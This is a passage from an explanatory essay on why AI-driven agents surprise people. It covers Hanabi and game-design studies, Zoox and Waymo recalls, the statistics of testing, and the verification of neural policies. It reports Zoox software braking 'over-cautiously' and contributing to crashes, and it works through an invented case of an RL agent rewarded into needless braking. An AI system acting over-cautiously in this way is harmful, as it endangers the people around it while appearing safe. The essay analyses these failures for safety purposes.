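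Two experienced designers tried to reconcile these wishes when Partlan, Kleinman and colleagues (2021) asked them to plan a stealth game in which a swarm of robots hunts for the player, as described in *Design-Driven Requirements for Computationally Co-Creative Game AI Design Tools*. The designers hoped for a tool that would suggest surprising variations, but wanted to fix the robots' behaviour at some point so that it would be "predictable to players in the end". They also wanted the robots to keep flaws that players could learn to exploit. One designer wanted to step in if the robots found a hidden player three times in a row. A robot that picks one of four hiding places at random will do that once in 64 tries on average, and the unlucky player will feel cheated even though the robot followed the rules.

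These designers describe surprises that a player can make sense of afterwards. The robot came round the back because the player had made a noise, and next time the player will keep quiet. AlphaGo's move 37 was a surprise of this sort, since its purpose became clear about a hundred moves later. A good player can work out the reason for a clever move from the game itself, but a Hanabi code such as "red means discard your fifth card" has no reason within the game, so a person can learn it only by watching the agent for a long time. This would explain why experience did not help people get on with Other-Play, and why off-belief agents did better.

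The Hanabi studies give fairly good evidence that unreadable behaviour can frustrate people, at least when they depend on the agent and know the game well. The evidence that players enjoy a surprise once they understand it is weaker and comes mainly from what designers say. None of these studies kept an agent's surprising moves the same and varied only whether players learned the reason for them. Three games may also have been too few for participants to get used to Other-Play. Scores rose between the first set of three games and the second, but participants changed teammates in between, so they may simply have been getting better at Hanabi.

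Players can also think they understand an agent when they don't. PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning* describes a popular but false theory that the game's robots were learning players' habits, because they seemed to search favourite hiding places and find better angles of attack. The developers had written that behaviour. The theory seemed to explain the robots' surprising behaviour, and a player who believed it might have kept changing hiding places unnecessarily, since the robots didn't remember the old ones.

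## How unexpected manoeuvres by automated cars lead to crashes

The rest of the argument's second premise is that unexpected actions by automated cars contribute to crashes. In the simplest case, a car brakes harder than the driver behind expects, and that driver can run into it. Such a misjudgement can do more harm than in *ARC Raiders*, where a player who misunderstood the robots lost a good hiding place at worst.

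### The arithmetic of a sudden stop

Two cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with a gap of 15 metres between them. The driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds after the front car starts to brake. He then brakes at 6 m/s², which takes 6 metres per second off his speed every second. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from a speed v covers v²/(2b) before it stops. The cars therefore collide if

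vt + v²/(2b₂) > g + v²/(2b₁)

where t is the reaction time, g is the gap, and b₁ and b₂ are the braking rates of the front and rear cars. The left side is the distance the rear car needs. The right side is the distance it has, which includes the front car's own stopping distance.

| Front car brakes at | Driver behind reacts after | Distance needed | Distance available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
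| 8 m/s² | 1.5 s | 41.25 m | 29.06 m | Collision |
| 3 m/s² | 1.5 s | 41.25 m | 52.50 m | Stops 11.25 m short |
| 8 m/s² | 0.6 s | 27.75 m | 29.06 m | Stops 1.31 m short |

In the first case, the driver behind has been braking for only half a second when he hits the stopped front car at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). In the second case, the cars never come closer than 8.25 metres. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the cars collide if the front one brakes harder than about 4.3 m/s².

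In the last row, the front car brakes as hard as in the first, but the driver behind avoids a crash because they expected the stop, had a foot over the brake and reacted in 0.6 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need a gap of at least 27.2 metres to avoid the crash. But drivers choose their gap partly by how they expect the car ahead to behave, so a wrong expectation can lead them to follow too closely as well as react more slowly.

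Forbidding hard braking would not solve the problem. If a child stood 20 metres in front of the first car, braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car after 14 metres. At 3 m/s², the car would hit the child at about 10 m/s. An automated car has to brake hard when, and only when, there is a good reason.

### Zoox's needless braking

In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating sudden braking by automated cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. It closed the case with *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which covers 258 vehicles. NHTSA used Zoox's data on occasions when its driving software had commanded hard braking, and determined that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries.

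Zoox recalled the software in March 2025. It acknowledged that the software may have braked unnecessarily hard because it reacted "over-cautiously" or wrongly anticipated a collision. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), the letter acknowledging the recall, this could happen when a motorcyclist comes up fast behind the car or when a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk.

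Braking for a motorcyclist behind can cause the collision it is meant to prevent. Suppose the rider is travelling at 20 m/s and the car at 15 m/s, with the same gap, reaction time and rider's braking as in the first row of the table. If the car keeps its speed, the rider only has to slow by 5 m/s and comes no closer than 5.4 metres. If the car brakes at even 3 m/s², the rider needs 63.3 metres to stop but has only 52.5 metres available.

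Zoox had updated all the affected vehicles by 7 November 2024, four months before it filed the recall. NHTSA closed the investigation partly because the company's data showed that the update had resolved the problem. The case is good evidence that needless braking can contribute to crashes, because NHTSA itself examined the braking events and reached that conclusion. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the file gives no mileage.

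### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a much larger fleet. Its recent recalls mostly concern the opposite fault, in which cars kept going when they should have stopped. For example, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but not stop.

The best-documented case involves school buses. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In Atlanta, a Waymo with no safety operator drove past the entire left side of a stopped bus while students were getting off. NHTSA recorded the incident when it opened an investigation in October 2025.

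Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces an error around school buses to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars have features meant to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused the error before the release. After it, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of its way.

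The first known event came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Police issued 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in cars passing buses. The company installed new software on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and recalled 3,067 of them in December. It reported no collisions.

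The behaviour surprised Waymo as well as the bus drivers. The engineers had the code and the logs, and they had made the change to the predictions, but they noticed its effect on school buses only after the cars were on the road. Once they looked, they could explain it in a sentence or two. According to the argument's fourth premise, such an explanation would be available before release.

The repair may not have worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. However, the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating further incidents in Austin, including those on 12 and 14 January 2026.

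In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The Austin district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

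Bot Mutiny (2026), in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, adds that the regulator keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. If most of the incidents did come after the fix, either the fix was incomplete or a second fault produces the same behaviour, though the regulator's query is not a finding that the fix failed. A bystander couldn't tell which of the two was the cause, and a correct explanation of the first fault would not reveal the second.

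### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Six times in Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

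By 29 June every Waymo able to drive without a person had software intended to correct this. The company had also started using better information about planned closures and let remote staff help more if a car got into a construction zone. But cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock.

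California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall related to closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy.

Press reports disagree on the size of this recall. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. Waymo's official filing for the earlier construction-zone recall also lists 3,871, so a reporter may have carried that number over.

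Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for intersections where a person directs traffic, and this one did follow a crash. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If so, the car may have treated the instruction as over once it could no longer see the officer, whereas most human drivers would remember being told to wait. Waymo has not confirmed this explanation.

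Some crashes involving automated cars begin with an unexpected movement by a person rather than the car. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, though the agency is still investigating how the car behaved.

Waymo's recalls therefore provide plenty of evidence that automated cars do things nobody expected, but much less evidence that this leads to crashes. Only one of the behaviours described here led to a reported collision. The others can still be dangerous, since a car that drives past a stopped school bus could hit a child who steps out in front of it.

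### How much of this is reinforcement learning

The Zoox case may be an example of learned behaviour, and some researchers cite it as one, but neither of NHTSA's Zoox documents mentions RL. When software wrongly predicts a collision, the error could come from a policy trained by RL, a forecasting model trained on recorded traffic, or a safety margin that an engineer set by hand.

Waymo's filings on school buses and construction zones do not mention RL either. In the school bus filing, Waymo attributes the fault to a new method of predicting other road users. Developers can train a predictor without rewards, by comparing its forecasts with what the road users did next.

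Waymo's cars learn to drive partly through RL. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes three systems built on the same underlying model. The Driver produces the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic for it to practise in, and the Critic, which is a different kind of critic from the one the CoinRun agents had, evaluates how well the Driver drives. The Driver learns by RL inside the Simulator.

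The Driver also learns from real trips. The Critic flags poor driving in the trip records, and Waymo generates better alternatives for training. Engineers then train a smaller model to imitate the large one, because the large one can't run on a car in real time. A separate layer on the car checks the paths that the smaller model proposes.

Waymo does not report how much of the finished car's behaviour comes from RL. The small model on the road is a copy of a large one, so an explanation of the large model might not be faithful to the small one. An explanation of the Driver's choice of path could also correctly show that the car moved off because it was blocking a bus, without showing why the software had calculated that it was.

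In research, RL sometimes controls the whole car, as it did with the *D'BEAST* agent in the CARLA simulator.

Waymo calls its Simulator "closed-loop", meaning that each action changes what the Driver observes next. If the Driver brakes, the simulated vehicle behind can respond, and the Driver learns from that response. In a replay of real traffic, if the Driver brakes where the original car did not, the vehicle behind carries on as recorded and passes straight through the Driver's car.

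The simulated drivers' reactions are therefore important. In an invented example, a cyclist waiting beside a crossing will ride out with probability p. Braking hard always avoids hitting the cyclist but loses the agent 20 points for the delay, while any collision loses it 1,000 points. If the simulated drivers behind always stop in time, braking is the better choice whenever p is above 2%. If one real driver in ten would fail to stop, braking loses 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 120 points on average and is the better choice only when p is above 12%.

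An agent trained among the faultless drivers will therefore brake too readily whenever p is between 2% and 12%. It would have learned the behaviour that its rewards encouraged, and its simulator scores would not reveal the fault. Its developers would first notice the fault when another driver hit the car from behind. NHTSA's files give no sign that this happened at Zoox, and an engineer who set the braking threshold by hand could make the same mistake. But this is one way RL could cause the kind of needless braking Zoox described.

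### A good average and odd failures

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than its recalls might suggest. In December 2025, Waymo reported more than a ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, after well over 100 million driverless miles. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes, a twenty-fold reduction. The size of the reduction depends on which human drivers Waymo compares its cars with, since crash rates vary by road and time of day, but a difference this large would be hard to explain by that choice alone.

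A low crash rate and strange failures are compatible because the average gives most weight to ordinary driving. Suppose that human drivers have 100 serious crashes per billion miles in all conditions. An automated car has 5 per billion on 99.99% of its miles. On the remaining 0.01%, which involve some unusual situation, it has 10,000 per billion. Its average is

0.9999 × 5 + 0.0001 × 10,000 ≈ 6

crashes per billion miles, or 94% fewer than the human drivers. In the unusual situation, it is still 100 times as dangerous as they are. (These figures are invented too.) Someone deciding whether robotaxis should replace human drivers across a city would mainly want the average, while a school whose buses stop on the route needs to know about the exception.

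Waymo's school bus failures were rare in this sense. NHTSA noted in October 2025 that the company's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 citations issued between 25 September and 14 November amount to about one per 1.2 million miles. The true rate of illegal passes was probably higher, because police don't see every one. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and Waymo looked at how often they do before deciding on the recall.

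Crash statistics also leave out much of what this section describes. They don't include a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or the cars that drove into closed lanes, if they got out without a collision. Even some crashes go unreported, since only three of the four Zoox collisions were reportable under NHTSA's standing order on crashes of automated vehicles. When someone runs into the back of a car that braked for no reason, a count based on which vehicle struck the other would attribute the crash to the driver behind.

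A fault in automated cars' shared software can also appear across a fleet almost at once, whereas one person's odd habit affects only one car. Seven Waymos entered lanes under construction on the same day in May 2026, and a single release spread the school bus fault to thousands of cars.

A good safety record applies only to the software version that produced it. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the school bus fault, so none of those miles could have revealed it. The fleet was then driving two million miles a week and would have needed almost a year to cover the same distance with the new release.

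## Why testing and proof do not cover every case

Waymo's school bus fault reached the road despite the company's checks on new software. The argument's third premise is that such faults will keep getting through because neither testing nor proof can yet rule them out. Testing falls short in large part because of the numbers involved.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a car fails with probability p on each test drive, and the drives don't affect one another. The chance of n drives in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, such a clean record would be unlikely, so the record limits how high p can plausibly be. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had a chance of only 5%:

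(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 drives without a failure, a developer can be fairly confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 drives. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 drives are too few to establish that.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars kill people no more often than human drivers do, a company would need to drive them 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. If the cars killed people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within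 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

Fleets have grown a great deal since then, and Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. But the calculation covers only deaths and requires that none occur over that distance. Waymo also reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies that its cars were still in about 185.

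Driving can settle questions about more common events. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo therefore had about 64 crashes, and human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance. Chance alone might move the 64 up or down by about 16, which is far too little to explain the difference.

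However, an average over all miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle one unusual situation. If a situation comes up once per million miles, Waymo's cars have met it about 271 times. Even if they handled it correctly every time, the upper bound on their failure rate in that situation would be 3/271, or about one in 90.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. In a mailing-list message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini defends the RAND conclusion but notes that it depends on this assumption. A software update can violate that assumption, as Waymo's school bus release did.

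If a release has a 1% chance of containing a new fault that would kill someone once per million miles, that possibility adds 0.01 × 1/1,000,000 to the expected death rate. This is one death per 100 million miles, nearly the rate for human drivers. More driving with the old release can't reduce this figure, but driving with the new one can, because a fault this severe would have only a 5% chance of not appearing in 3 million miles. The old miles still have some value, since most of the code usually carries over. Their value depends on how likely the update was to break something, which engineers have to judge from the change itself.

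### Combinations of features and long drives

Miles are a crude unit for testing because most of them are alike. A developer might instead describe each scene by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark, the road is wet, a lane is closed or a cyclist is present. Twenty such features give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible scenes, and simulating each for one minute would take about two years of simulated driving. Thirty features give more than a billion scenes, and the list still leaves out speeds, distances and what happened a few seconds earlier.

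Developers don't need to test every combination of features if a fault depends on only a few of them. If each feature appears independently in half the test scenes, a fault that needs three of them will appear in about one scene in eight. But the important features are often rare on real roads. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of scenes, all three will appear together in about one scene in a million. In Waymo's crash at an intersection, an officer was directing traffic by hand, and something hid the officer at the wrong moment. A test team could easily include each of these features in its scenes but never both in the same scene.

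The number of decisions in a drive creates a different problem. The *D'BEAST* agent, which chose an action every fifth of a second, would make 18,000 decisions in an hour. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error in the hour is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or 1.8%. To bring the hourly risk down to one in a million, the agent could make only one serious error in about 18 billion decisions.

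An agent's errors aren't independent when its decisions affect what it sees next. A car that drifts slightly off its usual line gets a view that was rare in training, so its next decision is more likely to be wrong too. A developer who tests single decisions against recorded drives will miss this, because the recording follows the original driver's line whatever the agent decides.

### Searching for failures

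Developers can use falsification to search for a situation in which the agent fails, rather than wait for a rare failure to occur. For a self-driving car, the search might begin with a simulated cyclist waiting behind a parked van. A program runs the scene and records the smallest gap between the car and the cyclist. It then reruns the scene with different cyclist speeds and starting times, keeping the changes that shrink the gap. If the gap reaches zero, developers can replay and study the crash.

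Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo was a search of this kind, but it used a trained opponent instead of the simulated cyclist. It found a weakness that games against ordinary strong opponents had not revealed.

If a search finds no failures, either the agent can handle every version of the scene or the search missed the ones where the agent fails. Some of the failures a search finds will hardly matter. For example, a crash with a cyclist riding at 80 km/h on the wrong side of the road is little help in judging whether a car is fit for release.

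Developers can judge how much a failure matters by estimating how often it would occur. Simulation that concentrates on rare events lets them do this without running millions of uneventful drives. Say a hidden cyclist rides out in front of a car on one pass in 100,000. (The figures are invented.) The simulator makes this happen on half of all passes, which is 50,000 times as often. In 1,000 simulated passes, the cyclist rides out 500 times and the car crashes 20 times. To correct for the exaggeration, the developers count each crash as 1/50,000 of a crash, which gives

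20 / (1,000 × 50,000) = 0.0000004

or one crash in 2.5 million passes. Without the exaggeration, they would have needed about 50 million passes to see 20 such crashes.

The method is efficient because developers choose in advance which situations to make more frequent. Developers who had not imagined that a car might wrongly calculate that it was blocking a school bus would have had no reason to include that situation. The estimate is also accurate only if the simulated cyclist rides like a real one and the assumed figure of one in 100,000 is right. If cyclists ride out on one pass in 10,000, crashes will be ten times as common as estimated.

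### Proving that one decision is safe

Verification proves that a property holds for every case in a defined set, rather than checking a sample of cases. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about one decision from proofs about a whole sequence of events.

A single-step property consists of a set of inputs, X, and a set of unsafe outputs, Y. The policy satisfies the property if no input in X produces an output in Y. In an example from the survey, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. X contains every sensor reading that differs from the true one by at most a given amount of noise, and the policy passes if none of those readings makes it choose to go forward.

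The input set X is usually infinite, so a program can't try every input. Some verifiers translate the network and the property into logical constraints and use a solver to search for an input that breaks the property. If one exists, the solver returns it, so developers can also use these tools for falsification. Other verifiers calculate limits on the network's outputs for all of X at once.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the limits work. Its single input x is a sensor reading between 0 and 2. It has two internal units, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

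h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The car accelerates if y is above 1.5, and the developer wants to prove that this never happens. As x goes from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as x reaches 2, so it never exceeds 1.5.

A simple verifier that works through the network layer by layer misses this. With x between 0 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. The verifier therefore calculates a lower limit for y of 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 and an upper limit of 2 − 2 × 0 = 2, which is above 1.5. The upper limit is too high because it combines h₁ = 2, which requires x to be 2, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be 1 or less.

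Splitting the input range tightens the limits:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Limits on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 2 | Undecided |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Safe |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | Undecided, so split again |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | Safe |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | Safe |

The three safe ranges together cover every reading from 0 to 2, so the proof is complete.

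The calculated limits always include every output the network can produce, and usually some that it can't. The policy is safe on X if the calculated range lies outside the unsafe set, and unsafe if the whole range lies inside it. If the range only partly overlaps the unsafe set, the policy could be safe or unsafe. For example, had the car accelerated whenever y was above 0.9, the limits of −2 to 2 would have overlapped the unsafe set as before, but a reading of 1 really would have made the car accelerate. Marzari and colleagues formally define this method to report a violation only when the whole range is unsafe, so the absence of a report doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

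Splitting takes little work with one input. With 20 inputs, halving every range once creates 1,048,576 pieces. Modern verifiers choose their cuts carefully and track how units such as h₁ and h₂ move together, so they often need far fewer. In the worst case, though, the work still grows exponentially. Checking a network of this type is NP-hard, so a method guaranteed to be fast on every such network would also provide fast solutions to many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This limit concerns the hardest cases, and verifiers do succeed on many particular networks.

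### How far the tools get

A developer who learns that a policy is unsafe for some inputs will want to know which ones, so they can retrain the policy or block it on those inputs. Finding all of them is #P-hard. Problems in this class involve counting solutions, which is generally harder than deciding whether one exists. The survey reports how several tools performed at this task on small policies for VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task; LunarLander, a simple landing game; and Dubin's rejoin, in which one simulated aircraft has to join another in formation.

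| Task | Tool | Share of the unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact method | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

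The exact method took an hour and three-quarters on VCAS, the only task for which the survey gives an exact result. On larger networks, exact methods tend to split the unsafe region into so many fragments that the computer runs out of memory. RF-ProVe and ε-ProVe are much faster because they guarantee their results only with high probability. On LunarLander, every tool missed about a quarter of the unsafe region. A developer who blocked everything a tool found would still release a policy with unsafe inputs, without knowing where they were.

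These policies are small networks that receive a short list of numbers. A camera adds a difficulty that faster computers would not remove, because a developer has to define the set of images that a proof should cover. The developer can define the set as every image that differs from one photograph by a little noise, and some verifiers can handle that. But the property that matters on the road concerns every image with a cyclist in it, and nobody can write that set down as ranges of pixel values. A proof about noise around 10,000 photographs does not cover a cyclist in a new photograph.

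### Proving that a whole drive is safe

A policy can make an acceptable choice at every step and still end up in a crash. Suppose a developer proves that no single decision moves a car more than 2 centimetres to the left. If the car moves 2 centimetres left at every decision, five times a second, it will be a metre out of position after ten seconds. The proof is correct, but it covers only one decision at a time, which is too short a span to rule out this drift.

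Multi-step verification checks whether a policy interacting with its surroundings in a closed loop can reach an unsafe state, such as a collision, from any of a given set of initial states. This requires a mathematical model of the surroundings as well as the network, because each action changes what the agent observes next.

One method applies the limits from the small network repeatedly. It calculates every state the car could be in after one step, then every state it could reach from those, and so on. Each round makes the calculated region slightly too large, and the excess compounds. If the region widens by 10% at each step, an uncertainty of 10 centimetres in the car's position grows to almost 12 metres after 50 steps, or ten seconds of driving. That is wider than three traffic lanes, so the region will include collisions even if the real car never leaves its lane. The verifier can tighten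 the region by splitting, with the drawback already described.

The developer can avoid following the car through time by finding a set of states that contains the starting states and no crashes, and that the car can never leave in one step. A car that starts inside this set stays inside it for ever. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the set might contain every state in which the car can still stop within the clear distance ahead. A formula that defines such a set is called a control barrier function. Where one exists, it can support a proof that the car will not crash, however long the drive.

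Finding that formula is difficult for a complicated system, so researchers often train another neural network to supply it. They then have to verify the second network, and Marzari and colleagues conclude that this approach moves the problem of proof without removing it. The proof also depends on an accurate model of the system. A set calculated for dry asphalt will include states from which the car can't stop on ice.

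Some requirements describe a sequence of events, such as "once a school bus has its red lights flashing, stay stopped until they go off". Developers can express these precisely in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. But a verifier must then track how far the sequence has progressed as well as the state of the road, which can make the system it checks exponentially larger.

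An agent that remembers past observations is even harder to verify. If a police officer tells a self-driving car to wait and then moves out of its view, the car has to remember the instruction. Proving that it always does so requires knowing which memory states can arise from real sequences of events. Current methods include many states that can't arise, so they raise false alarms or fail to reach a result.

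Multi-step verification has no standard benchmark, so it is hard to compare tools or track progress. Marzari and colleagues attribute the lack of a benchmark to the difficulty of modelling surroundings and uncertainty. The best-documented results therefore concern single decisions, whereas most crashes and recalls of automated cars involve events over several seconds.

### Would a smaller domain help?

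However, a developer only has to verify a car for the conditions in which it will drive. A shuttle that follows one route at 15 mph in daylight faces far fewer situations than a robotaxi in a large city. If the restriction cuts the 20 yes-or-no features to eight, 256 scenes remain, and a team could test every one. Lower speeds also shorten the time a multi-step proof has to cover, because the car can stop sooner.

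The reply is correct but limited, and it suits machines that already work in controlled places. The resulting proof holds only while the car stays within the domain, so something has to detect when the car has left it. Waymo's cars were not supposed to drive through freeway construction zones, and the company named failure to recognise the zone as one of the faults. A proof that covered only open lanes would still have been valid when the cars drove into closed lanes.

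Restricting a self-driving shuttle to a short route doesn't reduce the number of pixels in its camera image or keep people from stepping into the road. If a team excluded every unpredictable pedestrian from the shuttle's operating domain, it could prove a good deal about the shuttle but could never run it.

Games are the most favourable domains for testing and proof, because the game's code defines everything that can happen. Go has a small board and a few exact rules, yet no one has proved that the Go program KataGo plays soundly in every position, because there are far too many positions to check and adversaries keep finding new ones in which it fails. An exact model of the environment makes a proof possible in principle, but the agent's policy can still be too complicated for anyone to complete one.

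### Proofs written by AI

A stronger reply comes from ordinary software, where proving that a program meets its specification has recently become far easier. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. One of the best-known examples is the proof of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) argued that AI would change this. A language model may write nonsense, but nobody has to trust the model, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. The model can try again until the proof is valid.

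Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote about 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

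The team began with existing tests that feed a library large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic restated the expected result of these tests as a property of the compiled program: for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof of that property, which the proof checker Rocq examined. The results cover 239 entry points, each a place where a test feeds data into a library. Claude also fixed bugs it found along the way.

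These proofs greatly weaken the third premise for ordinary software, where the claim that proof is too expensive is now out of date. Self-driving cars contain a lot of ordinary software, and developers could try the same method on it, possibly including the hand-written parts of a shield.

The neural network that drives the car is harder to verify than conventional code. A conventional program has functions, loops and named variables, which a proof can deal with one at a time. For instance, it can show that a loop never reads past the end of a list, and then rely on that fact everywhere else. The weights of a neural network have no such divisions. An AI might still find a workable proof for a particular network, perhaps by proposing a barrier function for a checker to test. This seems a promising use for proofs that take little effort to produce, but the October project did not attempt it.

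Anthropic's proofs assume a model of a RISC-V processor, whose instructions have exact published definitions, and of the behaviour of the Linux operating system. A proof about a driving policy would need an equivalent model of rain, worn tyres and nearby drivers. If that model is wrong, even a flawless proof will not show how the policy behaves on a real road.

### No complete specification of good driving

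It is useful to prove that a program exits normally without crashing, partly because this means the same thing for nearly every program. But it is far from a full description of correct software, since a payroll program that pays everyone twice can also exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break a program's unwritten rules and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

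Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that proofs have become easy to produce, so the difficulty now lies in the specification and the model. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they support it with examples. In one benchmark, AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. The descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

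Another of their examples begins with the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) An AI tool translated the claim into formal language and added the unflagged assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the starting condition can never be true. Any conclusion follows from a condition like that, so a proof checker accepts the theorem. Similarly, a developer could prove that a car never crashes "within its operating domain" after defining the domain so badly that it includes no real street.

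A specification for driving is especially hard to write. The rule "never collide" is not enough, because a parked car satisfies it, and so does a car that brakes hard under every railway bridge, as long as the driver behind stops in time. The developer could add a rule against needless braking, but would then have to define "needless" in a way that covers a plastic bag, a child's ball and a motorcyclist coming up from behind. Rules also conflict. Drivers normally stay on their own side of a solid line, but they cross it to get round a fallen tree when they judge that reasonable in the circumstances.

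Game developers also have difficulty writing down everything they want from an agent. Sony's team could not copy Gran Turismo Sophy's racing etiquette from a rulebook. The designers whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed wanted opponents that are fun. Hanabi has an exact score, but it doesn't measure whether a human partner can follow the agent's hints. If designers could write down everything they wanted, they could train the agent on it directly, and many of the surprises that worry them would not arise.

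Partial specifications are still useful. A proof that a car always stays stopped while a school bus's lights are flashing would be valuable even if it covered nothing else. But the rule needs careful wording. An engineer might reasonably add an exception for a car that is blocking the bus, since the bus may need to get past. Waymo's cars wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus, so they would have obeyed this rule as written, and the proof would have been valid.

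## Explaining an action by what the agent observed

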